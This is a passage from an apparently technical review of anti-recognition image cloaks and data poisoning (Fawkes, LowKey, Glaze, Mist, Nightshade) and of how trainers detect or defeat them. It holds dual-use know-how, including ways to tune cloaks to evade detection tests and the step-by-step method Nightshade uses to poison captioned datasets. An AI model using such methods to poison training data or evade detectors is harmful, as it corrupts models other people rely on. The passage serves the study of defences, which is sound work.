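If the trainer has some of Alice's original photos, her photos should form two groups, one at her true position and one near the target. Shan and colleagues ran k-means with two centres on every class. For the cloaked person, the two centres were 3 standard deviations further apart than the average for normal classes. This test makes only one comparison per person, so under the same bell-curve assumption, fewer than one clean person in 500 would score that high by chance.

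Alice can make detection harder by choosing a target at average distance instead of the farthest one. This reduced the gap between her two centres to within 1 standard deviation of the normal average, so a trainer would have to flag at least about 16% of clean people to catch her. Protection remained at 100%, and Shan and colleagues report that average and farthest targets protected equally well, both on their own models and on Face++.

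That 100% probably doesn't apply to a trainer who can run the two-cluster test, because it was measured with a recogniser that learned only from cloaked photos, and the test requires originals. When Shan and colleagues mixed originals into the training data in a separate experiment, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the person's photos were unaltered. A trainer with enough originals to see two clusters may therefore already be able to recognise Alice.

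The proposed remedy for leaked originals is a second account under another name, with photos cloaked to imitate Alice's true features. With such an account, protection stayed above 87% as long as originals made up less than 31% of her photos. But the second account's photos would be unusually close to Alice's originals in feature space, and a trainer could look for that too.

### A two-dimensional example

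Suppose the latent space has only two dimensions. Alice's unaltered photos are centred on (0, 0), and Bob's on (−4, 0). The farthest candidate target is at (10, 0), and one at average distance is at (6, 0).

The centres of two clean people's photos in the collection are 6 apart on average. Splitting one clean person's photos into two clusters gives centres 4 apart on average, perhaps because some photos are much older than others. Both distances have a standard deviation (SD) of 1.8. The trainer flags a pair of people whose centres are at least 2.5 SD closer than average, and a person whose two clusters are at least 2.5 SD further apart than average. When the cloaking process runs to the end, the cloaked photo is still 0.6 from the target.

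| Cloak | Centre of cloaked photos | Distance to target | Distance to Alice's originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest target, full run | (9.4, 0) | 0.6 (3.0 SD below average) | 9.4 (3.0 SD above average) |
| Farthest target, stopped at 20% | (8, 0) | 2.0 (2.2 SD below) | 8.0 (2.2 SD above) |
| Average target, full run | (5.4, 0) | 0.6 (3.0 SD below) | 5.4 (0.8 SD above) |
| Average target, stopped at 20% | (4.8, 0) | 1.2 (2.7 SD below) | 4.8 (0.4 SD above) |

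In every row, an unaltered photo of Alice at (0, 0) is closer to Bob than to her own cloaked photos. If a recogniser has only cloaked photos of Alice and matches each new photo to the person with the nearest centre, it will label the unaltered photo as Bob.

The full run to the farthest target fails both tests, but a cloak stopped early narrowly passes both. With the average target, the distance between the two clusters is well within the normal range, but a full run still ends too close to the target.

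Combining the two replies doesn't fix this. Because 20% of a shorter distance is a smaller gap, Alice would have to stop even earlier. At 30%, her cloaked photos would be centred on (4.2, 0), about 2.3 SD closer to the target than average, and an unaltered photo would be only slightly closer to Bob than to them. Shan and colleagues evaluated each reply separately against the test it was meant to evade, and do not report a cloak that used both.

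The average target works in this example only because clean people's photos vary so much. If a typical clean person's clusters were 1 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a gap of 5.4 would be 8.8 standard deviations above the mean. An extractor that groups each person's photos more tightly might expose a cloak that passed in the 2020 experiment.

### What a trainer could do next

These tests come from the Fawkes paper itself, which used one dataset and tried only simple statistics. Each test reduces a person's photos to one or two centres, ignoring the shape of the group, the direction in which it has moved, and any traces the perturbation leaves in the pixels. Shan's 2025 dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, repeats the two tests without new detection results. Both texts also state that the maximum-distance target evades the two-cluster test,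 which contradicts the result just before it. "Maximum" is probably a slip for "average".

A trainer may not know which extractor the owner used, and a different one may show a different displacement. The way software crops a face can also matter. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) tested perturbations meant to stop a recogniser from matching the altered photo itself. One standard attack lost 56% of its measured protection when they aligned and cropped the faces, as deployed systems do, instead of shrinking the whole photo.

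The largest omission is that Shan and colleagues changed the cloak after seeing each test but did not then adapt the test to the new cloak. A trainer who knew about early stopping could lower the detector's cut-off, or run Fawkes on clean photos to learn where early-stopped cloaks end up in feature space.

Alice doesn't know which test or cut-off the trainer will use. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that the trainer has the advantage of moving second, because an owner can't alter a photo once someone has scraped it. *SoK* (2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, accepts that a recogniser that keeps adapting may eventually defeat cloaks of this kind.

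Experiments on a related kind of tool, which alters the photos a recogniser is asked to identify, suggest how much adaptation can matter. In *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let the recogniser add each matched photo to its reference collection, and protection from one leading tool fell below 20%. For Fawkes itself, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a classifier on cloaked and clean photos instead of using distance tests, and it caught 99.8% of the strongest cloaks.

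## A classifier trained to recognise face cloaks

The distance tests for Fawkes need photos of the cloak's target or unaltered photos of the person. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues needed neither, because they trained a classifier on examples they made with the public cloaking tools. A trainer can do this without understanding the tool, using only a web page that takes in a photo and returns a cloaked one.

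The experiments used two cloaking tools, Fawkes and LowKey, and the FaceScrub dataset, which has more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. Shan and colleagues had also used FaceScrub for the distance tests.

### How LowKey works

LowKey came out in January 2021 with its own website. Unlike Fawkes, it has no target person and pushes the features away from their original position in four extractors at once. Leaving out scaling factors, the software looks for the δ that maximises

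the sum over extractors of ‖Φᵢ(x) − Φᵢ(x + δ)‖² + ‖Φᵢ(x) − Φᵢ(blur(x + δ))‖², minus α · LPIPS(x, x + δ)

The blurred term rewards perturbations that survive smoothing, so the result has fewer sharp lines and less fine noise. A penalty with weight α limits visible change, in place of a fixed budget. The software also crops and aligns the face as part of the calculation, because commercial services do this before extracting features.

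*LowKey* reports that Amazon's recogniser ranked the right person first for 93.7% of new photos when the reference photos were clean, 77.5% when they were cloaked with Fawkes at its highest setting, and 0.6% when they were cloaked with LowKey. For Microsoft's recogniser, the figures were 90.5%, 74.2% and 0.1%.

### The detection experiment

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked the photos of 45 people, then used the photos of 25 people to train the detector and those of the other 20 to test it. The detector was MobileNetV2, a small image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They fine-tuned it for three passes over the data to predict whether a tool had altered a photo.

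They trained separate detectors for Fawkes 1.0, the April 2021 version, and for LowKey. The Fawkes detector was trained on equal shares of cloaks from each of the tool's three strengths. Every test used as many clean photos as cloaked ones.

| Tool and setting | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, high | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.9999 |
| Fawkes, mid | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.9991 |
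| Fawkes, low | 99.1% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.9972 |
| LowKey | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.9997 |

With equal numbers of clean and cloaked photos, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.2%. At that rate and 99.8% recall, precision would be about 83% if one photo in a hundred were cloaked, and 33% if one in a thousand were. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider false alarms a minor problem because the trainer loses only a clean photo. That is reasonable for a celebrity with a hundred photos online, but less reasonable for someone with two.

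Cloaks were easier to detect in this experiment than they would be in scraped photos. All the faces were aligned in advance, and a photo that a website has shrunk and recompressed may carry a fainter trace of the cloak. For LowKey, the team also resized images to 112 × 112 pixels, but their description doesn't make fully clear whether they resized the clean photos in the detection test too. If they didn't, the LowKey detector could have learned to detect the resizing, a problem that doesn't affect the Fawkes results.

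### From one tool to the other

A detector trained only on Fawkes caught 99.8% of LowKey's cloaks, with 99.0% precision. A detector trained on LowKey caught only 43.9% of Fawkes's strongest cloaks, though it raised almost no false alarms.

The low recall makes the second result look worse than it is. The AUROC was 0.983, so the detector nearly always gave a cloaked photo a higher score than a clean one, but more than half of the cloaked photos scored below the cut-off it had learned from LowKey. A trainer could catch most of them by lowering the cut-off, but would need a few Fawkes examples to know how far to lower it.

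The difference may come from the training examples. The Fawkes detector was trained on both faint and strong cloaks, while the LowKey detector was trained on cloaks of a single strength. Two tools are also a small sample, and both compute their perturbations from the gradients of face-recognition networks, so the result is weak evidence about tools that work differently.

### What the classifier learns

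Distance tests use only a photo's position in latent space, where a cloaked photo of Alice can look like an ordinary photo of someone else. The trained classifier uses the pixels. It is trained on pairs of cloaked and uncloaked photos that differ only in the perturbation, so it can't tell them apart by who is pictured and has to learn the traces the cloaking tool leaves.

Fawkes computes a different perturbation for every photo, but the perturbations can share a texture because Fawkes makes them all with the same networks and the same kind of step. They are sometimes visible in high-resolution photos. *Oriole* (2021) describes wrinkles, shadows and irregular purple spots on a boy's face after cloaking with Fawkes.

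A classifier can detect a cloak whose trace is too faint to see, because the trace recurs all over the image. Suppose a cloaking tool raises some measure of local texture by 0.4 standard deviations in every 8 × 8 block of pixels. A cut-off halfway between the clean and cloaked averages classifies a single block correctly only 58% of the time. A 112 × 112 photo has 196 such blocks. If they vary independently, averaging them divides the standard deviation by 14. The gap between the clean and cloaked averages is then 5.6 standard deviations, and the halfway cut-off is right 99.7% of the time. Neighbouring blocks are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a network can also combine many measures of texture.

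Radiya-Dixit and colleagues do not analyse what their classifier responds to, so the explanation that it detects the cloaking tool's texture is an inference. Two of their results support it. The classifier worked on 20 people who were not in its training data, and it caught 98.4% of Fawkes's weakest cloaks. Stopping the cloaking process early let an image pass a distance test because its features had moved less, but a weaker cloak still carries the tool's texture.

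Two studies of "unlearnable" datasets also suggest that networks learn perturbations easily, though neither concerns face cloaks. The images in these datasets carry perturbations that distract a classifier from the content. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, found that a network's early layers, which handle simple local patterns, tend to pick up the perturbations. Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, note that a straight boundary can separate the perturbations that earlier tools of this kind add to one class from those they add to another.

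### Why the trainer moves last

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe cloaking as a game played in rounds. In each round, owners post newly cloaked photos, and the trainer adds them to the photos already scraped. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, but an owner's new method applies only to new photos.

Suppose the trainer finds a way in round 10 to resist the cloaks of rounds 1 to 9. The trainer can then rely on the old photos alone, because faces change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research in which a recogniser trained on photos of people at 20 still recognised them at 30. They conclude that there can be no arms race, since better cloaks cannot protect photos that have already been scraped.

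The trainer also knows more than the owner, who has to choose a cloak without seeing the recogniser and never learns whether it worked. The trainer can study the public cloaking tool for as long as they like.

They tested two ways of using this advantage besides detection. One was to fine-tune the feature extractor on clean and cloaked photos of 265 people, so that it learned to give both versions the same name. Before this step, the recogniser misidentified cloaked users in 55% to 77% of cases, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Afterwards, it misidentified cloaked users no more often than it did the average person.

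The other strategy was to wait for a newer extractor. Fawkes 1.0 gave complete protection against the extractor it was designed to fool, but failed against MagFace, an extractor published a month before that version came out. LowKey still worked against MagFace, but it caused errors in only 16% of cases against an extractor that the team built from CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with captions. Updating Fawkes did not protect its earlier users either. When half of a person's photos had cloaks from the first version and half from version 1.0, the extractor that version 1.0 defeats when used alone misidentified the person only 6% of the time.

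A test on everyday photographs covers a longer period. Researchers altered pictures to fool four classifiers available in 2015, and the classifiers' top-five accuracy (how often the right label was among their top five guesses) fell from 93% to 0%. A classifier from 2020 scored 86% on the same altered pictures and 97% on clean ones. This doesn't prove that every cloak will fail in time, but an owner needs a cloak that works against all future recognisers, because the trainer needs only one that gets past it.

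*SoK*, which Fawkes's developers helped write, adds that a company holding a protected photo can try to break the protection as often as it likes. One success is enough, because modern recognisers need only one clean reference picture.

How much a detector hurts someone who cloaks their photos depends on whether clean photos of them are also online. If Alice has cloaked every photo and the trainer drops them all, the recogniser has no picture of her, which is what she wanted. If one clean photo exists, dropping the cloaked ones leaves the trainer with the picture they need. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unprotected upload could undo much of the protection even without a detector. They also warn that detection can expose people, since police might take an interest in someone who tries to hide their face.

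### When the attacker moves last

Detectors have a much worse record against adversarial images at test time, when an attacker alters a picture so that an already trained classifier mislabels it. The detector is also already in place, so the attacker can adapt to it.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who does not know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained network. An attacker who targeted the detectors could evade all ten.

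One of the ten detectors closely resembles the face-cloak detector. It is a classifier trained on clean and altered images, and on handwritten digits it caught 98% of altered images from an attacker who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then merged the detector and the original classifier into one function with an extra class for "altered", and searched for small perturbations that produced a wrong label without triggering that class. They succeeded every time, and the average size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

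The attacker hardly needed to know the exact detector. Against a method closely related to this one, the attacker trained a substitute detector on separate data and used it to fool the real detector in 98% of cases.

On CIFAR-10 the same kind of detector did badly even against attackers who didn't know about it, with a 40% false positive rate at 70% recall. Face cloaks may be easier to detect because they probably need larger perturbations. The attack that Carlini and Wagner used is designed to find the smallest change that changes one known classifier's output, while a cloak must move an image's features a long way and still work on recognisers its maker has never seen.

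Tests in feature space had the same weakness as the distance tests for Fawkes. One detector flagged images that fell in sparse regions of a network's latent space, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of altered images scored as more typical of their new class than the originals had been.

Another detector worked on handwritten digits because the attack happened to make the border pixels slightly positive, when they are nearly always exactly zero. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, so the difference disappeared. A high detection rate may therefore reflect how someone prepared the images, which is why the resizing for LowKey matters.

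### A proof that robust detection is hard

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε of x.

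Anyone with such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, one that never rejects, that is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image z, the classifier proceeds as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.

If z lies within ε/2 of the original x, the search must succeed, because the detector accepts x. Any image it finds lies within ε/2 of z, and so within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label is correct.

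Robust classifiers have proved very hard to build, so the theorem is a useful check on claims about detectors. One detector's published results on CIFAR-10 implied that a classifier could reach 75% accuracy under perturbations for which the best known classifier reached 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had results that implied a far more robust classifier than any then known. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as if they held against all attacks.

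The search in step 2 is far too slow to run on a real network, so the proof does not give a practical classifier, and it does not strictly show that any of the 12 claims is false. The theorem also applies only to measures of distance for which the sum above holds, which excludes, for example, the number of pixels in an adversarial patch.

For cloaks, the theorem's most important limit is that it concerns the worst possible perturbation within ε. A photo that someone has already posted carries one fixed perturbation, so 99.8% recall on Fawkes does not imply a breakthrough in classification. This difference also explains why Carlini and Tramèr, who both co-authored the face-cloak paper, could be so sceptical of detectors when an attacker can adapt to them, yet so confident in detectors trained after the cloaked photos are posted.

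A tool's developers could still train their own detector, as the attacker does, and compute cloaks that evade it. The experiment on Fawkes and LowKey used the tools as published, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would detect such cloaks. But the attacker could download the new version and retrain the classifier, and photos already online would keep their old cloaks.

### A tool with a secret for each user

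Radiya-Dixit and colleagues allowed one possible exception. If a tool used secret randomness for each user, a model that learned to resist one person's cloaks might not resist another's. Copies that the trainer made with the public tool would then be poor examples of the cloaks on users' photos. They noted that existing tools did not do this and called designing one that does an open problem.

No published face cloak seems to have solved it since, though some tools come close in some respects. *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (Chow, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes Chameleon, which computes one mask per person and subtracts it from all of that person's photos. A service that the user trusts can add the mask back and recognise the face normally, but this doesn't work with another person's mask. Chow and colleagues report that the protection holds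 up against trainers who adapt.

Although the mask is secret, the procedure that makes it is public, so a trainer can compute masks for thousands of other people and look for what they have in common. Reusing one mask also creates a risk that Fawkes avoids. Anyone who obtains both the original and protected versions of a single photo can subtract one from the other, recover most of the mask, and probably undo the protection on the person's other photos.

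*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) presents FaceCloak, which makes a personal mask from one photo. It generates a handful of synthetic pictures of the person and computes a mask that works on all of them. This makes personal masks easier to produce, but the code is public, so someone training a detector can make masked examples just as easily.

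CUDA, Sadasivan and colleagues' method for protecting whole datasets, uses a real private key. The key determines a random filter for each class, which slightly blurs every image in that class. A classifier trained on these images learns to link the filters to the labels and learns little about what the images show. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on clean images was 18%, compared with 95% after normal training. Sadasivan and colleagues also tried to break the protection by training a network to reverse the filters, but this failed at the blur level they recommend for CIFAR-10.

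A natural next step for faces would be to give each person their own filter. This might prevent a recogniser from learning to undo everyone's cloaks at once, but the cloaks could still be detected. The key hides which filter a user has, but the type of filter is public, so a trainer could draw thousands of random filters of that type and teach a classifier to recognise the blur they share. To defeat a trained detector, different users' cloaks would have to share no recognisable trace, which is a stronger requirement than the one in the open problem.

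Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that even a tool with secret randomness would remain vulnerable to a trainer who simply waits for a better recogniser.

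## Style cloaks on artwork and an outlier detector

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained their classifier on examples of cloaked faces. Shan and colleagues gave their detector only the artist's original works when they tested whether a trainer could find art cloaked with Glaze. The detector missed at least 47% of the cloaked works, and at least 35% of the works it flagged were clean.

### From a target style to a cloak

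Glaze first chooses a target style from 1,119 candidates drawn from WikiArt, a public collection of paintings. It averages the features of a few works in each candidate style to get a centre, and does the same for the artist's own works. It then ranks the candidates by their distance from the artist's centre and picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles, a pool of about 280 styles.

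The lower limit keeps out styles that are too similar. An Impressionist painting cloaked as Fauvism, for example, might produce imitations that look no different to most people. Shan and colleagues give no reason for the upper limit. A nearer target probably requires a smaller perturbation, and for Fawkes an average-distance target also made the cloaks harder to detect.

Next, the software has Stable Diffusion repaint the artwork x in the target style T. The result, Ω(x, T), shows the same scene in, say, the manner of Van Gogh. The software then runs 500 optimisation steps to find the δ that minimises

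‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0)

The squared distance shrinks as the cloaked picture's features approach those of the repainted one. The rest of the formula penalizes visible change. The penalty is zero as long as the LPIPS distance stays within the budget p, and beyond that it is α times the excess. With p = 0.05, a cloak at an LPIPS distance of 0.04 has no penalty, and one at 0.06 has a penalty of 0.01α.

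The search can therefore exceed the budget slightly if that brings the features close enough to the target. *Rethinking the Invisible Protection against Unauthorized Image Usage in Stable Diffusion* (An, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reported an average LPIPS distance of 0.0555 between 24 originals and their cloaked versions. LPIPS also doesn't cap the change to any single pixel. The largest change to a pixel value averaged 174 out of 255, far more than the 8 or 16 that many other tools allow.

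### Why the target shows the same scene

Suppose the extractor's features divide neatly into content and style, and an artist's harbour scene lies 8 units from a Van Gogh landscape in content and 3 units in style. If the landscape were the target, the squared distance would be 64 + 9 = 73, and 88% of it would be content. The search would use most of the allowed perturbation to shift the image's features from boats towards fields. If the target were instead the same harbour repainted in Van Gogh's manner, the content distance would be close to zero, so the squared distance would be about 9 and nearly all of it would be style.

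This means the software does not have to define style, which Shan and colleagues consider impossible to do in one way for all art. They suggest that Impressionism probably shows more in colour and Cubism more in shape. For the same reason, the separation of style from content is only approximate. When An and colleagues passed a Glaze-cloaked painting of a person and an animal through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, the output showed two cubist faces, one of them in place of the animal, so this cloak had changed some of the content too.

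A style cloak also doesn't have to move a picture's features all the way to the target style. A face recogniser outputs one name, so a face cloak has to push the features across a boundary between people. A generator's output is continuous, so any shift in the features changes its pictures a little. Shan and colleagues argue that a partial shift is often enough to spoil an imitation, for instance by mixing Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes into a realist portrait. An effective style cloak may therefore leave a picture's features close to where they started, which makes it harder to detect by distance.

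### Twenty originals and a boundary

In the detection test, the trainer has 20 works that are certainly the artist's originals. A network trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss turns them into features. Contrastive training teaches a network to place similar samples close together and away from the rest, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains. The similar samples are usually two altered copies of one image, such as copies with different crops and colours.

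The trainer then fits a one-class support vector machine to the 20 sets of features. An ordinary support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes. The one-class version has examples of only one class, so it draws a fairly tight boundary around most of them. A new work with features z gets the score

score(z) = Σ aᵢ k(zᵢ, z) − ρ

where zᵢ are the features of the originals, k measures similarity, and the fitting process chooses the weights aᵢ and the threshold ρ. The detector flags the work if the score is negative, meaning that it is not similar enough to the originals. The trainer also sets a limit on the share of originals that may fall outside the boundary. At a limit of 10%, for example, at most 2 of the 20 may do so. Shan and colleagues do not report this setting or their choice of k.

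On works by four living artists, the outlier detector's precision was below 65% and its recall below 53%. The paper doesn't give the base rate. If half of the test images were cloaked and precision and recall were at these limits, the false positive rate would be about 29%. If the scores were also bell-shaped, the average cloaked work would score only about 0.64 standard deviations further out than the average clean one.

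A detector like this would not help a trainer much. In a portfolio of 100 works, half of them cloaked, it would flag about 27 cloaked works and 14 clean ones. If the trainer removed these, about 40% of the remaining works would still be cloaked. In a separate experiment, artists rated Glaze's protection as successful in 87.2% of cases when only 25% of the works were cloaked.

Some trainers wouldn't need the detector, because 20 verified originals are enough to adapt a generator to the artist's style. The detector would be more useful to a company that wants whole portfolios, but using it would require verified originals from every artist.

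### Why the detector missed so many

The best-supported explanation is that the detector's features mostly describe content, which the cloak barely changes. In Shan and colleagues' imitation experiments, a captioning model described the cloaked works correctly. A filter that compares images with their captions probably wouldn't flag them either. The contrastive network was trained on photographs of objects and animals, and if its training treated recoloured copies as the same image, it learned to ignore some aspects of style.

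The cloak may also have little effect on any network except the one it targets. The evidence is mixed. Cloaks computed on one generator's extractor still protected against a generator that used a different one, with success rates above 90%. Cloaks also affect some networks built for other tasks. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) found that commercial detectors of AI-generated images, especially Hive and Optic, did much worse once Glaze had altered the images. Those detectors may depend on fine texture, which a contrastive network is less likely to encode. Running the same support vector machine on the generator's own features would help settle the question, but Shan and colleagues report no such test.

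The variation among an artist's own works may also be larger than the shift a cloak causes. In *CAT*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) took four photos of one person, protected each with nine methods, including Glaze and Mist, and used Stable Diffusion's encoder to map the images into the latent space that cloaks target. The protected copy always lay further from the clean photo than a copy with random noise did. In a two-dimensional map of the latent space, however, the images formed four groups, one for each photo, with the clean, noisy and protected copies together.

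If the same is true of paintings, a cloaked work lies closer to its own original than to the artist's other works, and it would not be an outlier even with the right features. Four photos of a face are weak evidence for this, and the mapping method, t-SNE, preserves neighbourhoods better than distances. An artist's portfolio probably varies more than photos of one face. In Shan and colleagues' survey, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their career.

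An outlier detector that checks works one at a time can miss a real shift in their features. In a simple model, an artist's works vary independently in 100 features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distance from a clean work to the artist's average is about 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A cloak that moves a work by 3, in a direction unrelated to how the work already differs from the average, raises the typical distance to √(100 + 9) ≈ 10.4. This increase is only about 0.6 of the standard deviation in distance, close to the separation estimated for the real test.

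Testing a whole group of works could be much more sensitive. In the same model, the averages of two sets of 20 clean works lie about 3.2 apart, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If cloaking moves every work in one set by 3 in the same direction, the distance grows to about 4.4, more than 5 standard deviations above normal. Glaze's cloaks may share a direction to some extent, because Shan and colleagues recommend using one target style for all of an artist's work. But a new medium or a change of style would also move the average, so a trainer would have to rule those out. No one seems to have tried such a test on cloaked art.

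The small number of originals may also have hurt detection, since 20 points give little information about the shape of a region in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Shan and colleagues did not vary the number, so there is no direct evidence for this. A boundary that was merely too wide would miss cloaked works but rarely flag clean ones. The low precision suggests that the boundary was also in the wrong place, unless cloaked works made up only a small part of the test set.

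### How much the test can show

Each of the four artists supplied 26 to 34 works. The team set aside 20 originals per artist, which left 24 to 56 clean works in total, assuming they used no others. With 40 clean works, a measured false positive rate of 29% would be compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 43%.

The detector was also weaker than it needed to be. Shan and colleagues call it state-of-the-art, but it combines a general-purpose network with a type of classifier they cite from a 2003 paper. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced a contrastive method specifically for finding unusual images. It trains the network to tell an image from shifted versions of itself, which might make it more sensitive to changes that leave the content alone. The Glaze test also didn't give the detector any cloaked examples, which *LightShed* uses to identify images altered by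 Glaze and similar tools.

Glaze's developers ran the test, and Shan's 2025 dissertation repeats the same figures. Peng and colleagues point out that Glaze's code is not public and that the application doesn't let users set an exact perturbation budget, so outsiders can't easily run a closer version. Independent studies have concentrated on protection instead. *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training* compares Glaze, Nightshade and Mist. *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness*, by Nasyrov, Bach and Laube, studies how compression, scaling, blurring and sharpening weaken Glaze 2.1. There seems to be no published independent test of an outlier detector on Glaze, Mist or a newer style cloak.

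### Checking whether a picture survives reconstruction

A more promising signal comes from the encoder that the cloak attacks. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, ran a Monet painting through Stable Diffusion without a prompt, which should return roughly the same picture. The clean painting came back almost unchanged, while the cloaked version came back looking closer to its target, Picasso's Cubism. A trainer could measure the difference using only the encoder Φ and the decoder D:

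reconstruction error = ‖x − D(Φ(x))‖²

This method needs no originals by the artist, and it compares each picture with its own reconstruction, so the artist's range matters less. Detailed pictures probably reconstruct less well than plain ones, so a trainer would still have to learn how much reconstruction error is normal for clean art.

Cao and colleagues used the reconstruction error to remove cloaks and did not measure how well it detects them. Their software searches for a picture that stays close to the cloaked one but reconstructs well. They rebuilt Glaze from its paper and counted how often a classifier placed the imitations in the artist's genre. The rate was 90.8% after training on uncloaked art, 42.5% after training on cloaked art, and 87.0% after training on cloaked art they had cleaned.

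They also tried to make cloaks that reconstruct well by adding the reconstruction error, weighted by β, to Glaze's objective. At β = 40, the cloaks still protected the style, with an imitation rate of 40.8%. At β = 1,000, the rate rose to 77.1% and most of the protection was lost. This hints that misleading the encoder conflicts with surviving reconstruction. But because these figures measure imitation, they do not show whether the cloaks at β = 40 would have passed a check on reconstruction error.

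### Mist and its fixed pattern

Mist, a tool that Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, released for the same purpose, attacks two parts of the generator at once. A generator learns by adding noise to a picture's features and predicting that noise. Mist looks for the δ that maximises

w · (prediction error on x + δ) − ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x + δ)‖

Raising the prediction error makes the picture hard for the generator to interpret, and Liang and Wu found that this produces chaotic content in the imitations. The other part of the formula pulls the picture's features towards those of a target image y. A weight w, normally 10,000, balances the two parts. Mist runs 100 steps and caps the change to each pixel value at 17 out of 255.

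Glaze makes a new target for each artwork, but Mist by default uses the same target for every artwork, a dense pattern of the word "MIST". Mist's perturbation can therefore look like a faint watermark. *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (2025) describes the effect of Mist and two similar methods as an afterimage of the target. Martin and colleagues consider Mist's traces more noticeable than Glaze's.

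A fixed target should help a trainer detect cloaked pictures. Anyone can compute Φ(y) for the pattern and check whether a picture's features are shifted towards it, much as the Fawkes test looked for two people whose features were too close. Even if each picture is shifted only slightly, a spectral or group test could detect the shift that many of them share. Liang and Wu ran no detection test, and an artist could evade this check by choosing a different target.

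Of the four target images Liang and Wu compared, a plain black one protected least. High-contrast images protected better, and repeating patterns held up better when someone cropped and resized the picture. But strong contrast and repetition probably also make the trace easier to recognise.

Reconstruction error may work less well on Mist than on Glaze. An and colleagues found that Mist-protected pictures differ less from their reconstructions. When they applied the cleaning method from *IMPRESS* to these pictures, it strengthened the "MIST" pattern instead of removing it.

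Newer tools aim at other parts of the generator. *StyleProtect* (2025), for example, targets the layers that respond most to style, so checking only the encoder might miss its cloaks. The generator may also help find perturbations. Qiu and colleagues traced protected images back to noise and had Stable Diffusion regenerate them with neutral prompts, which separated the original content from the perturbation. They show example pictures but do not report a detection rate.

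## Concept poisoning and the filters used on image-caption datasets

The outlier detector for Glaze needed verified originals, but a company that trains a large generator on millions of captioned images can't get these from everyone who made the images. It depends on filters that need little computation and can run over the whole collection. Nightshade poisons collections of this kind. Shan and colleagues, who developed Nightshade, tested it against four filters and against a trainer who replaces every caption. None of these defences worked well, even though the team assumed that the trainer knew the method and had the generator that Nightshade used to compute its perturbations.

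### From a dog to a cat

Suppose that an image owner wants a generator to draw cats when people ask for dogs. Nightshade makes the poisoned images in four steps:

1. Choose captions that are clearly about dogs, and take the real photographs that belong to them.
2. Ask a clean generator for "a photo of cat" many times. The resulting pictures are the anchor images.
3. Pair each dog photo x with an anchor image y, and search for the δ that brings Φ(x + δ) as close as possible to Φ(y) while the LPIPS distance stays within the budget.
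4. Publish the altered photo with its original caption.

In the tests, the perturbation budget was 0.07 and the search ran for 500 steps. A person still sees a dog in the altered image, and the caption still fits. A generator trained on the image and caption learns to connect the word "dog" with features close to those of a cat.

The anchor images come from a generator because it tends to draw typical cats that resemble each other. Similar anchors pull the dog photos in roughly the same direction, so fewer poisoned images are enough. Real cat photos would pull them in many directions because they vary in pose, background and lighting.

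The method for art styles is the same. To turn "fantasy art" into Impressionism, the owner takes fantasy pictures with matching captions and uses the generator to make Impressionist paintings as anchors. Glaze's target is the same scene in a new style, but Nightshade's anchor shows a different scene, so the perturbation also shifts the image's features toward different content. This probably matters less for Nightshade, because the anchors vary in content but all have the same style, and a generator trained on a hundred such pairs should mainly learn that style.

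### How few images are enough

Shan and colleagues poisoned one generator that they trained from scratch and three existing ones that they trained further. They used CLIP to classify 1,000 pictures from each poisoned generator, and counted the attack as successful when a picture showed something other than the concept in the prompt. Clean generators make this mistake less than 8% of the time. The attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned images, and more than 84% of the time with 200. Of the pictures that still showed the right concept with 50 poisoned images, people judged only 20% usable.

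The number of poisoned images an attack needs depends on how many clean images related to the concept it has to outweigh. For the generator trained from scratch, a 90% success rate required about 2% as many poisoned images as clean ones, or 100 against 5,000. Most words are rare in web captions, so a few hundred poisoned images can matter in a collection of millions.

The damage also lasts. After poisoning a generator with 500 images, the team trained it on another 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. Trainers therefore have good reason to look for poisoned images before training.

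### Filtering by training loss

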